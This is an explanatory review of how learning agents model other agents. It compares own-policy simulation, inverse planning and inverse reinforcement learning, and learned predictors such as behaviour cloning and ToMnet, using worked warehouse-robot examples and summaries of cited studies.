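# How learning agents model other agents: simulation, learned prediction and interaction

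## What it means for a learning agent to model another agent

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how one agent can predict another. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do, such as a robot, a poker program or a driver. One of the field's oldest methods, fictitious play, dates from 1951. Each player in a repeated game counts the other's past moves and uses their frequencies to predict the next move. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or the kind of behaviour it tends towards.

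In about the simplest case, a warehouse robot waits at the middle of an aisle, with shelf A at the left end and shelf B at the right. It sees a second robot roll one metre to the left, which must be heading for one of the shelves. Each shelf has room for one robot at a time, so the first robot aims to go to whichever shelf the second is not heading for, but it cannot see the second robot's order list.

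Suppose the observer starts with even odds. Suppose it also reckons that a robot bound for A would make that leftward move 90% of the time, and a robot bound for B 30% of the time (a pallet sometimes forces a detour). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of shelf A:

P(A | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A second leftward move, if the same odds hold for it, raises the probability to 0.9. The hard part is getting the 90% and the 30% used in this calculation. Approaches to agent modelling differ mostly in where they get these numbers, and one approach doesn't use them at all.

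### Games with several learners

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The *state* is the whole situation, including where both robots stand, what the shelves hold and what is on each order list. An *observation* is the part of the state that one agent senses. At each step the agent picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, such as +1 for a delivered item or −1 for a blocked aisle. It tries to maximize its total reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. Its *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns its observations into action probabilities. A *belief* is a probability distribution over something the agent cannot observe, like the 75–25 split between the shelves.

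Put several such agents in one world and the result is a *stochastic game*. Each agent i has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on what everyone does:

T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N)

This is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the N agents take actions a₁ to a_N. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that the agents in most of these games act simultaneously, so none can see the others' choices before acting. Each agent has to either predict those choices or act without a prediction.

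If the agents receive only observations, and not the full state, the game is a *partially observable stochastic game*. *SOM* (2026), a paper on opponent modelling for agents built on language models, defines an agent's policy in such a game as depending on its own history, meaning all its past observations, actions and rewards. This makes the colleague harder to predict, because it acts on a history that the observer has never seen. Two colleagues with identical policies may turn different ways in situations that look the same to the observer.

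Experimenters usually control one agent and call the others "opponents", even when they are partners. Albrecht and Stone trace this habit to early work on chess and similar games. "Co-player" is the neutral term. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the co-players come from two fixed sets of policies, one for training and one for testing, and none of the policies changes with experience. The set in *SOM* also includes adaptive co-players, which makes the problem harder.

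A reinforcement learner ordinarily assumes that the same action in the same state will have the same odds tomorrow as today. A co-player that learns breaks this assumption, even if the warehouse itself hasn't changed. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, the other's best reply is paper, but only until the first player learns to choose something else. To the second player, the environment has then changed. This is called *non-stationarity*, and some researchers describe it as a moving target. It directly affects fictitious play, which assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed. After three rocks and one scissors, fictitious play forecasts rock at 75%, and its assumption becomes less accurate the faster the opponent learns.

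An explicit agent model can help because it lets the learner separate what it knows about the other agent from what it knows about the environment. If the colleague used to push ahead and now gives way, the learner can revise its model of the colleague and keep everything it knows about aisles and shelves. It still has to update that model as the colleague's behavior changes.

### Three senses of "simulation"

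The observer can get its 90% from its own policy by entering the colleague's position, with shelf A as the goal, and reading off the probability of a move to the left. This is *own-policy simulation*. It can also use a planner, a program that searches for good routes to a given goal, to estimate how often a robot planning a trip to A would set off to the left. Working back from the move to the goal with such estimates is *inverse planning*. If both robots run software from the same supplier, the observer might run the colleague's actual program or a copy of it.

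People call all three methods simulation, but they fail in different circumstances. Own-policy simulation misleads when the colleague differs from the observer, for example because it turns more slowly or learned its job in another building. A planner need not resemble the observer, but using one assumes that the colleague pursues its goal sensibly. Running the real program requires neither assumption, but it does require the program's inputs. Even a perfect copy will predict the wrong shelf if it is given the wrong order list.

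Agents are often trained against copies of themselves. Maisonhaute and colleagues explain that in *self-play*, in the narrow sense, an agent learns against copies that share its policy. Own-policy simulation is then the same as running the other agent's code, so a good result in self-play is weak evidence that own-policy simulation would work on an unfamiliar agent.

Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, distinguishes own-policy simulation from planning with a model. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, the psychologists who proposed "inverse planning", meant that the observer inverts a *theory* of how planning works, although the name suggests that people run their own planner in reverse. They granted that reusing one's own planner would explain their data equally well. Gordon objects that a brain that already has a planner would have to acquire, store and operate a second,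 general model of planning for no apparent benefit. This objection applies only partly to robots, since a network that learned to fetch whatever is on its own list may have no input for a colleague's goal.

Suppose the observer fits a network to logs of a thousand of the colleague's trips, without assuming that the colleague plans or resembles anyone. This network is a *learned predictor*. The observer can also run it forward, predicting the next move, updating the imagined aisle and repeating the process for ten steps. Such a *rollout* is easily mistaken for simulation. Albrecht and Stone note that Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that samples possible continuations, can easily use fitted models of this kind. The approaches therefore differ in where the model comes from, rather than in whether the agent uses it to imagine the future. The source may be the agent's own policy, an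 assumption about planning, the other agent's program or a record of behaviour.

The observer can also learn what to do without modelling its colleague. Over many shifts, it tries both shelves in different situations and keeps doing what works, treating the colleague as part of the warehouse. This is *model-free learning*, and it never produces a prediction such as 90% or 30%. Researchers can therefore choose among three broad approaches: simulating the other agent, fitting a predictor to its behaviour, or learning what to do by interacting with it.

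### The same dispute about people

Philosophers and psychologists have debated since the 1980s how people model one another. Barlassina and Gordon review the debate in *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, revised 2017). According to *simulation theory*, I predict what a chess opponent will do by imagining myself in her place. I pretend to have her beliefs and goals, decide what to do, and attribute that decision to her. According to *theory-theory*, I apply psychological laws that I know but can't recite, such as that people who want something and believe an action will get it will normally take that action. Stich and Nichols compared the two methods to ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. Theory-theory is like calculating from aerodynamics, and simulation is like building a model of the plane and testing it. Simulation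 theorists add that we don't have to build a model of another person, because we can use our own minds as the model.

In 1987 Daniel Dennett argued that the difference between simulating another agent and applying a theory of it is an illusion. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on what I know of physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to have your beliefs should be different. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that I need a theory to simulate a system very different from me, but to simulate one that is relevantly similar I need only run the same process in myself. I think the reply works, but it means that simulation without theory is only as good as the similarity between the two systems. Simulation theory therefore predicts a typical mistake, the egocentric error, in which people credit others with the thoughts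 they would have had themselves. A robot with a full battery would make the same mistake if it simulated another robot without accounting for that robot's nearly flat battery.

Many theorists now accept some mixture of simulation and theory. In Heal's version, simulation covers thinking that makes rational sense. If you want sushi and believe a certain restaurant delivers it, I can work out that you will call the restaurant by imagining that I have the same want and belief. But if you have swallowed a drug, I can't work out its effect on your mind by imagination alone, and I need to know some facts about the drug.

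*Interaction theory*, which the philosopher Shaun Gallagher developed, rejects the other two theories' premise that people understand each other by inferring hidden mental states. According to the theory, people seldom make such inferences. They see what someone is trying to do in that person's movements, gaze and setting, and they respond, and most everyday understanding consists of this exchange.

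The three engineering approaches loosely resemble simulation theory, theory-theory and interaction theory. Inverse planning runs a planner, which resembles simulation, but its inventors saw it as closer to theory-theory. A network that maps situations directly to actions has learned from evidence, as theory-theorists say children do, but it need not contain any laws about beliefs and desires. Interaction theorists hold that people perceive intentions, whereas a model-free learner may not represent intentions at all. Findings about children therefore do not show which method suits a robot.

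### Two ways to classify the methods

Albrecht and Stone sorted the engineering literature into seven families, by what the model predicts and how it arrives there.

| Family | What the model predicts | A typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Probabilities of actions, fitted to past actions | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Probabilities of actions, from a list of known types of agent | Misleads if the true type is not on the list, and cannot tell that it is missing |
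| Classification | A label such as "aggressive" or "defensive" | Often needs much data; hard to update in mid-interaction |
| Plan recognition | The goal and, to some extent, later actions | Usually assumes the other agent is unaware of the observer |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, from nested "I think that you think" | Expensive; assumes a rational agent |
| Graphical models | Probabilities of actions, from a diagram of the agent's decision process | Copes poorly with long sequences of decisions |
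| Group modelling | The joint action, goal or plan of a team | Members' choices depend on one another in complex ways |

These families cut across the three approaches. Classification and most policy reconstruction yield learned predictors, while recursive reasoning belongs with simulation. Type-based reasoning can belong with either, because a type may be any black box that outputs action probabilities. Albrecht and Stone also place utility reconstruction under policy reconstruction. In this method, the modelling agent assumes that the other agent maximises some unknown quantity, estimates that quantity from the other agent's actions, and predicts by maximising it from the other agent's point of view. This is very close to inverse planning. The table has no row for learning to coordinate without a model, because the survey treats it as part of multi-agent learning more generally.

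The survey also lists assumptions that a method can make about the other agent, and this list is perhaps more useful than the families. The assumptions concern whether the agent sometimes acts at random, whether its behaviour changes, and whether the observer knows which facts its decisions depend on. The last is easy to overlook. If the colleague chooses shelves partly by battery level, and the observer cannot infer battery levels from what it sees, the observer's predictions may be unreliable however many trips it records.

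A newer scheme comes from Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others. Cuzzolin defines the machine version as a problem with two levels:

f_τ(A) = m  and  m(e) = o

Here A is an agent or a class of agents, and f_τ is the observer's learning process at time τ. The process produces a model m, which takes a scene e and returns a set of "insights" o. In the warehouse, A might be all delivery robots, e might be the aisle as the observer sees it, and o might be a prediction that the colleague is 75% likely to want shelf A, perhaps with a guess at the colleague's battery level.

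Albrecht and Stone's definition covers only m. Adding f helps because two observers may hold models that make identical predictions today but that they learned in ways that will work very differently later. Even with f, the definition alone excludes almost nothing, since a regularly updated table of move counts would satisfy it. Eight accompanying principles supply the restrictions. Among other things, an observer with no evidence should begin by simulating itself, at least if the other agent seems similar enough. It should then keep learning, both by watching and by interacting, and should combine simulation with hypotheses that it tests. Cuzzolin supports these principles largely with research on humans, so it is unclear how far engineers need to follow them. A robot that leaves the factory with logs of a million trips, for example, has little reason to begin by simulating itself.

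### Where the approaches part

The observer can make an estimate from its own policy on its first day, while a predictor fitted to the colleague's trips needs data from those trips first. Nobody can say in general how many trips the predictor needs, or whether its estimates will stay accurate if the shelf layout changes. The drawback of using the observer's own policy is that the colleague may behave differently, and it is unclear how different the colleague can be before these estimates do more harm than good.

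Simulation also takes computing time, which a moving robot has little of, and the time needed grows with every goal and colleague the robot considers. It grows faster still if the colleague is also predicting the robot, because the simulated colleague then contains a simulated robot, which contains another simulated colleague, and so on with no natural end. An agent that has to cut this series short must get the rest of its model from elsewhere, such as records or experience. It is also unclear whether two agents that predict each other can both be right, since each may change its behaviour because of its prediction.

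Even an accurate forecast may be useless. If both shelves had room for two robots, the observer could ignore the other robot and lose no time. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, often about other people, so when a model correctly predicts what someone will do, it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether it simulated that person or recalled a pattern.

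## The case for simulating the other agent

A competent agent already has a decision process that takes a situation and a goal and produces a sensible action. The case for simulation is that this process provides most of what the agent needs to model another agent. The robot waiting in the aisle has driven to shelf A and to shelf B many times, so it can use that process to predict how another robot would behave on either trip. It still has to work out which trip the other robot is on, but seeing a move or two may be enough.

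Rough arithmetic supports this. Identifying one goal out of three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information. One choice among five actions can carry up to 2.3 bits, so in the best case a single move is enough to identify the goal. Usually it takes more, because the first moves towards different goals are often the same. A predictor fitted from scratch has to cover every kind of situation the colleague meets. A simulating agent needs no second network and can revise its guess about the goal halfway through a trip, provided that the colleague decides roughly as it does.

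### Self Other-Modeling

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) turned the argument into an algorithm called Self Other-Modeling. The agent works out which goal would have led it to make the other player's moves, an idea taken from simulation theory in psychology.

The algorithm uses one neural network with three inputs:

f(s, z_self, z_other; θ) = (π, V)

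Here s is the situation, z_self is the goal of the player about to move, and z_other is that player's guess at the other player's goal. The weights θ are the numbers that training adjusts. The outputs are the action probabilities π and an estimate V of future reward. Both players see the whole board, so only the goals are hidden.

To choose its own move, the agent runs the network in the ordinary way. To model the other player, it runs the same network with the same weights from the other player's seat. It marks the other player's position as "me", puts its guess at the other's goal in the first goal slot, and puts its own goal in the second. A game then goes like this:

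1. At the start, the agent gives every possible goal equal weight.
2. The other player moves. The agent runs the network from the other seat, using its current guess, and gets a probability for each action the other player could have taken.
3. It measures the error as −log of the probability that the network gave to the real action. If the network gave that action 20%, the error is 1.61. If it gave 80%, the error is 0.22.
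4. It calculates how a small change in the guessed goal would change the error, and shifts the guess in the direction that reduces it. This is a gradient step. In most of the experiments the agent takes ten of them per move.
5. It picks the goal that now has the most weight, feeds it to the network in its own seat, and makes its move.

In step 4 the agent holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the inputs, the reverse of normal training. The weights change only at the end of each game, when standard reinforcement learning adjusts them using the agent's own reward. A goal such as "orange" is an item on a list, so it can't shift slightly towards "cyan". The agent therefore uses a smoothed random sample from the Gumbel-Softmax distribution, which allows small changes.

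The procedure makes two simplifications. In step 2, the simulated player receives the observer's true goal, although the real player can only guess it. This ends the chain of "I think that you think" after one level. In step 5, the agent discards its uncertainty, so it acts the same way whether the leading goal has 40% of the weight or 99%.

Raileanu and colleagues compared the algorithm with three baselines. The first had no model of the other player. The second used the same network with an extra output that predicted the other player's next action. The third, adapted from a 2016 method by He He and colleagues, predicted that action with a separate network and fed that network's internal state into the policy. A fourth agent, which received the other player's true goal, served as an upper bound.

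In the *coin game*, two partners move around an 8 × 8 grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each partner has a secret colour, and each makes ten moves. Both receive the same reward at the end:

R = (coins in the first player's colour)² + (coins in the second player's colour)² − (coins in the third colour)²

A player should therefore collect both players' colours and avoid the third, but it isn't told which of the other two colours is its partner's. Self Other-Modeling earned more reward than all three rivals, though less than the agent that received the true goal. The rivals collected their own colour and then took as many coins of the harmful colour as of their partner's. Yet the two rivals with predictors correctly predicted the partner's next action about half the time, out of five possible actions, so they could forecast moves fairly well without inferring the partner's goal.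 This is perhaps the paper's best evidence for including a goal in the model of the other agent.

In the *recipe game*, each player has a secret recipe of three items, such as two suns and a star, and the recipes overlap so that only one player can finish. A player that knows its opponent's recipe can grab the contested items first. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of its games against the rivals and lost about 15–20%. It lost by a wide margin to the agent that received its opponent's recipe.

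In the *door game*, the two players must take different roles. Five goals lie behind five doors, and a door stays open only while somebody stands on its switch at the far side of the room. One player must go for its own goal while the other abandons its goal, works out which door its partner wants, and stands on the right switch. The players come from a pool of five agents, each with its own policy, and they can't see which agent they are paired with. Self Other-Modeling still performed best on average, but its lead over the two predictors was smaller. An agent can simulate a partner only in a role it has learned to play itself, so it had to learn both roles before its simulations were useful.

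Across the three games, the agents settled on the correct goal and kept to it until the end in about 60–80% of episodes. When they found the goal in the coin and recipe games, they did so within five steps 80% of the time. They took longer in the door game, which partly explains their smaller lead there. Increasing the number of gradient steps per move from one to five improved performance in the coin game by 6.9%, but going from ten to twenty added less than 0.45%. The main drawback was that training took longer than for any of the other methods, because the agent has to run gradients back through the network at every move.

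These results show that own-policy simulation works under favourable conditions. The players had learned the same games, and even the five policies in the door game had trained by playing one another. Raileanu and colleagues left unfamiliar partners, and partners with different abilities or rewards, to later work. The goals also came from lists of only three, four or five. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* criticises Self Other-Modeling and its successors for relying on a fixed library of goals. This reduces modelling an opponent to identifying its task, and in many environments nobody can supply such a library.

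### Inverse planning

A planner can work out how to play a role that the observer has never played, so it avoids the difficulty in the door game. It needs a map, a list of what each action does, and a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the standard version. The observer first calculates the value of each action for each goal, meaning the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. It then assumes that better actions are more probable:

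P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then turns the probabilities round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

In the warehouse, suppose that the colleague can go left or right. If it wants shelf A, going right wastes 2 seconds. If it wants shelf B, going left wastes only 1.2 seconds, because a side aisle loops round to B. With β = 0.7, the first formula gives

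P(left | A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7 × 2)) = 0.8

P(left | B) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.7 × 1.2)) = 0.3

The observer starts with even odds and sees two moves to the left. If the same costs apply to both moves, then

P(A | left, left) = (0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.32 / 0.365 = 0.88

The observer can also predict the next move by averaging over the two goals. The probability of a third move to the left is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.74. Because the observer assumes rationality, it needs no record of earlier trips and can make predictions in a building where it has never seen anyone move before. Baker and colleagues make this point against older methods that estimated such probabilities from large sets of observed actions.

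The number β sets how closely the observer expects the colleague to stick to the best route. At β = 0, every action is equally probable whatever the goal, so the observer learns nothing by watching. At β = 0.1, the two moves to the left raise the probability of A only to 0.58. At β = 3, the first move raises it to 0.97 and the second to above 0.999. A high β therefore lets the observer decide quickly, but if the colleague was heading for B and only moved left to avoid a pallet, the observer becomes almost certain of the wrong goal. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off in fitting data, where a high β fits direct paths very well but wandering ones very badly, and a low β fits most paths tolerably but none closely.

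They tested the theory on sixteen people, who watched animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. The participants took the dot to be an alien, and when the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings closely followed the theory's predictions, including some that depended on routes the alien had not taken. When a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B and the alien walked round the wall anyway, people thought B less likely than when the wall was solid. The best version of the model allowed the alien to change its goal along the way, and it predicted the ratings better than a simple rule based only on the latest move. The experiment shows how people judge goals, but it doesn't establish how often such judgments are right about real agents in settings where the possible goals aren't marked.

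Another weakness is that the exponential formula treats mistakes as random slips. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which applies inverse planning to situations described in English, uses the formula but notes that it covers only non-systematic errors, while real planners make systematic ones. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, and then cannot open the next one. A perfect planner would have fetched two other keys first, so an observer that expects perfect planning has trouble explaining the agent's actions.

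Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model the *planning* as limited. Their imagined agent searches through a limited number of possible states, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When it sees a new action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit and extends only the plans that have run out. This method identified the blue gem as the goal even though the agent never got it. It was also more accurate than the method they compared it with, often with orders of magnitude less computation. Exact inference can still be computationally demanding. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the computation needed grows with the number of goals multiplied by the planning effort and the number of steps.

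Until recently, somebody also had to write the list of possible goals by hand. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) instead uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to propose them. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset first steers a robot arm through a task one to three times. The model then writes short Python programs, each a guess at the person's goal, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner scores each program by how sensible the person's actions would have been if that were the goal, and the model uses the scores to write better guesses.

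The planner's scoring compares what the person did with the alternatives. If the person has the arm set a mug on a coaster and keeps the mug upright all the way, the planner checks how many efficient ways of moving the mug would have tipped it. If most would have, keeping it upright was probably part of the aim. On four long tidying tasks, the system found the right program for three after a single demonstration. It then performed the task correctly in 42% of new scenes, and in 57% after three demonstrations. When Zandonati and colleagues removed the planner's scoring, the system never found the right program, and its success after three demonstrations fell to 10%.

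That is good evidence that the result came from the assumption of rationality, because the version without it had the same language model and much the same information. The sample is small (four tasks and twelve trials), and the robot started with a complete planner for picking up, moving and placing things. Zandonati and colleagues say that behaviour cloning, which copies the action taken in each situation, needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task, but they did not test it on their own tasks.

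### When the other agent's reward is unknown

A goal like "reach shelf A" is a simple kind of reward: the robot pays a small cost for each step until it arrives. Other agents may care about several things at once. A delivery robot might trade off speed against battery use and distance from people, and no list of destinations would capture that. *Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the approach to such cases by inferring the whole reward function from behaviour. In a common version, the observer chooses the features and estimates their weights:

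r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

Each φ measures something about taking action a in state s, such as seconds spent or metres from the nearest person, and each θ is the weight the agent gives that measurement. The observer searches for weights under which a good planner would behave as the agent did.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They first described the set of all reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. This set is always large. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, it includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every behaviour then earns the same reward. Ng and Russell added a criterion for choosing among the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007),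 kept them all and calculated a probability for each, much as inverse planning does for goals.

The observer can also learn more by choosing where to watch the agent. If both shelves are to the left, a move to the left doesn't show which one the colleague wants. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats this choice as an experimental design problem, in which the observer picks the environment it expects to reveal most about how the agent thinks, including things a reward function leaves out, such as biases in its attention.

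Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for rewards of the weighted kind above, the method's error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, rather than 1/√n as in earlier guarantees. Cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. The theorem measures error in the weights only so far as they affect behaviour, because no number of demonstrations can distinguish two sets of weights that lead to the same actions.

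Behaviour cloning already had a similar guarantee, and another of their theorems suggests why inverse reinforcement learning has no automatic advantage. For any policy p that a cloner might fit, however odd, there is a reward that makes p the best policy, provided the agent is also rewarded for keeping its actions varied, as most modern versions of the method assume. That reward is β × log p(a | s), which is higher for actions that p makes more likely. The assumption that an agent is rational therefore rules out no policy by itself. It reduces the data needed only when the observer also knows something about what the agent could want, such as a short list of features. In the shelf example, the observer needed so few moves because it knew there were only two shelves.

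An agent can avoid inferring what others want by assuming that they want what it wants. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used this shortcut to judge how well other agents are doing. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same predictor to the others' experiences to estimate how much it would have earned in their place. It uses this estimate to decide how much to help, for instance because it was trained to be averse to being far ahead of them.

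In one of the games, Clean Up, somebody must clean a river, without any direct reward, so that apples keep growing. An agent that has just cleaned looks badly off if judged only by its record so far, even though apples are on the way, so some versions add the observer's estimate of the future reward from the cleaner's position. Inequity-averse agents that judged others this way produced more in Clean Up than agents that could see the others' true rewards, and their worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In another game, Commons Harvest, the agents that could see true rewards had the highest total return.

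Every agent in the main experiments had the same reward function, which is the best case for this shortcut. Even so, an agent could only assess experiences like its own. An agent that only cleaned might stop receiving rewards for apples, and its predictor would then get worse at recognising what an apple was worth to another agent. Mohamed and colleagues had to keep replaying each agent's old rewards to prevent this.

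### Telling an agent from a random walker

All these methods start with someone pointing out which moving thing is the agent. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tried to do without that. In their August 2026 experiment, the system receives only a stream of images of a small world, and has to work out which changes come from an agent and what policy that agent follows. They propose using an agent's own decision process as the *prior*, the starting assumption about what an agent is like. If a modest variation on the system's own way of acting predicts how something moves, that thing is probably an agent. Kuhn and colleagues see this as a step towards AI systems that consider the aims of the agents around them when they act.

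The prior comes from a reinforcement learner that has already learned some other game. It has an encoder, which turns an image into a state; a transition model, which predicts the next state after each action; and a value network, which rates states. The new system starts with copies of all three. For each pair of successive images, it encodes the first one as the supposed agent would see it and predicts where each possible action would lead. It then rates those outcomes and converts the ratings into action probabilities P(aᵢ). Finally it mixes the predictions:

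p\*(s′ | s, A) = Σᵢ P(aᵢ) × q(s′ | s, aᵢ)

Here q is the transition model, s′ is the next state, and A stands for the assumption that an agent caused the change. The system adjusts its three networks to make the following loss as small as possible:

Loss = D_KL[ p(s′ | o′) ‖ p\*(s′ | s, A) ] + 10 H(P) + 100 R_encoder + 1000 R_transition + 1000 R_value

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the state the system reads from the next image, o′. H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Penalising it pushes the system to predict one particular action rather than a mixture of all of them. The three R terms measure how far each network has moved from its original weights, and they keep the model of the other agent close to the self-model it started from.

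Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15 × 15 grid. The prior agent had learned to collect three pieces of food. The agent to be modelled, the "expert", had learned to travel to the lower-left edge. A decoy moved at random in the same images. After watching, the system had to play the edge game itself, using the values it had attributed to the expert. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the expert's score. To do this, it had to follow the expert, ignore the decoy, and value the edge instead of food.

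They call the result preliminary. They tested only a small, fully visible world with one real agent and one decoy. They chose a prior agent with the same structure as the expert, and don't know how quickly performance would fall if the two were less alike. They did not try several real agents at once or agents whose policies change, and they have not systematically checked how much the results depend on the weights 10, 100 and 1000.

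The system never labels anything as an agent, so its ability to detect one can only be inferred from its score in the edge game. Kuhn and colleagues also report no run in which the same networks started from random weights, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the system's experience of being an agent and how much it could have learned from the images alone.

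## The case for learning to predict from behaviour

An observer can predict that its colleague will turn left without knowing why. If the colleague has turned left at a certain pillar on 95 of its last 100 trips, 95% is a good forecast, whether the cause is a worn wheel, a software bug or a sensible plan. The case for learned predictors starts from the premise that an agent model is useful if its predictions are accurate. Many agents are less rational than a planner assumes and not much like the observer. With enough records of their behaviour, a flexible network can learn habits that nobody would have thought to build into a planner.

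Some of the best evidence comes from people. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two options, with a table showing what each would earn. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people, who received no feedback between games. They then trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each option. They scored the existing theories on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and the network gets 100%.

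Nash equilibrium, which assumes that both players choose the best reply to each other, scored 24%. A theory in which people think one step ahead, dislike risk and sometimes make mistakes scored 82%. It treats mistakes as inverse planning does, with one value of β for every game. When Zhu and colleagues let networks set β and the theory's other parameters separately for each game, the score rose to 97%. People made more mistakes in games that are harder to work out, a regularity the fixed theory had missed. The 97% model still assumes that people weigh up expected payoffs, so the experiment supports learning from data more strongly than it supports doing without theory.

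### Copying what an agent does

The simplest learned predictor is *behaviour cloning*. The observer collects pairs of situations and actions, and trains a network to predict the action from the situation. The loss is the same −log error that Self Other-Modeling uses, averaged over all the pairs. If the colleague turned left in 90 of 100 identical situations, the loss is lowest when the network gives turning left a probability of 90%. Cloning is therefore a kind of counting, but the network also applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The observer can keep this network separate from its own policy, as one of the rivals to Self Other-Modeling did, and can get a prediction from one quick pass through it. Other predictors produce a heatmap of an opponent's likely goals or a short program that reproduces its behaviour, and some researchers build models of people on language models.

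Cloning works poorly when robots in a fleet behave differently. Suppose half the robots always turn left at a junction and the other half always turn right. A network fitted to all the robots' logs predicts the fleet average, a 50% chance of turning left, for every robot, even though each one always turns the same way. Fitting one network per robot avoids this, but then the observer can't predict what a new robot will do until it has logs from that robot.

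### The Theory of Mind network

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a single network to get to know new agents quickly. Their ToMnet has three parts:

1. The *character net* reads the agent's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers, and adds the lists together. The total, e_char, summarises what this agent is generally like.
2. The *mental state net* reads the current episode up to now, together with e_char, and produces a second summary, e_mental.
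3. The *prediction net* takes both summaries and the current situation. It outputs probabilities for the next action, for which object the agent will end up taking, and for where it will spend its time.

In each round of training, the ToMnet receives a few episodes from one agent and predicts what that agent does next. The loss for the next action is the same as in cloning, and it adjusts all three parts together. Because the agent differs from round to round, the weights come to hold what the agents in the population have in common, while the two summaries hold what is particular to the current agent. In Bayesian terms, the weights supply a prior and the summaries update it.

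The first experiment shows what such a prior does. The agents ignored their surroundings, and each had fixed probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew those probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how even the probabilities are. When α is low, nearly every agent takes one action most of the time, though which action differs between agents. When α is high, most agents mix all five.

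For an observer that knows α, the best prediction is

P(action) = (times the agent has taken it + α) / (all actions seen + 5α)

Before the agent has moved, every action gets 1/5, whatever α is. Then the agent goes up once:

α = 0.1: P(up) = (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.73

α = 3: P(up) = (1 + 3) / (1 + 15) = 0.25

In the first population, the observer already expected each agent to strongly favour one action, so a single move nearly settles which one. In the second, an agent that has just gone up probably does so only slightly more often than it takes any other action. In the formula, α acts as a number of imaginary earlier sightings of each action. One real sighting therefore outweighs the imaginary total of 0.5 in the first population (5 × 0.1) but has little effect against the total of 15 in the second (5 × 3). The agent would have to go up thirty times in a row to bring the second prediction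 to 0.73.

The ToMnet's predictions came close to the best possible ones without this formula. It trained on 1,000 agents from one population, with between zero and ten single moves from each. From these agents it learned how much one move should change a forecast, which depends on the population.

In the second experiment, the agents were perfect planners in small mazes with four coloured objects, and each strongly preferred one colour. After watching one episode, the ToMnet could predict which object the agent would head for in a new maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues then made the penalty for each step fifty times as large for a fifth of the agents, so these agents usually took the nearest object. If an agent had walked a long way to an orange object, the network predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in the maze, but if it had taken a nearby green object, the network mostly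 predicted that it would take the nearest object again. Inverse planning can draw the same conclusions without any training, but it needs someone to supply the planner and a list of possible penalties, which the ToMnet did not need.

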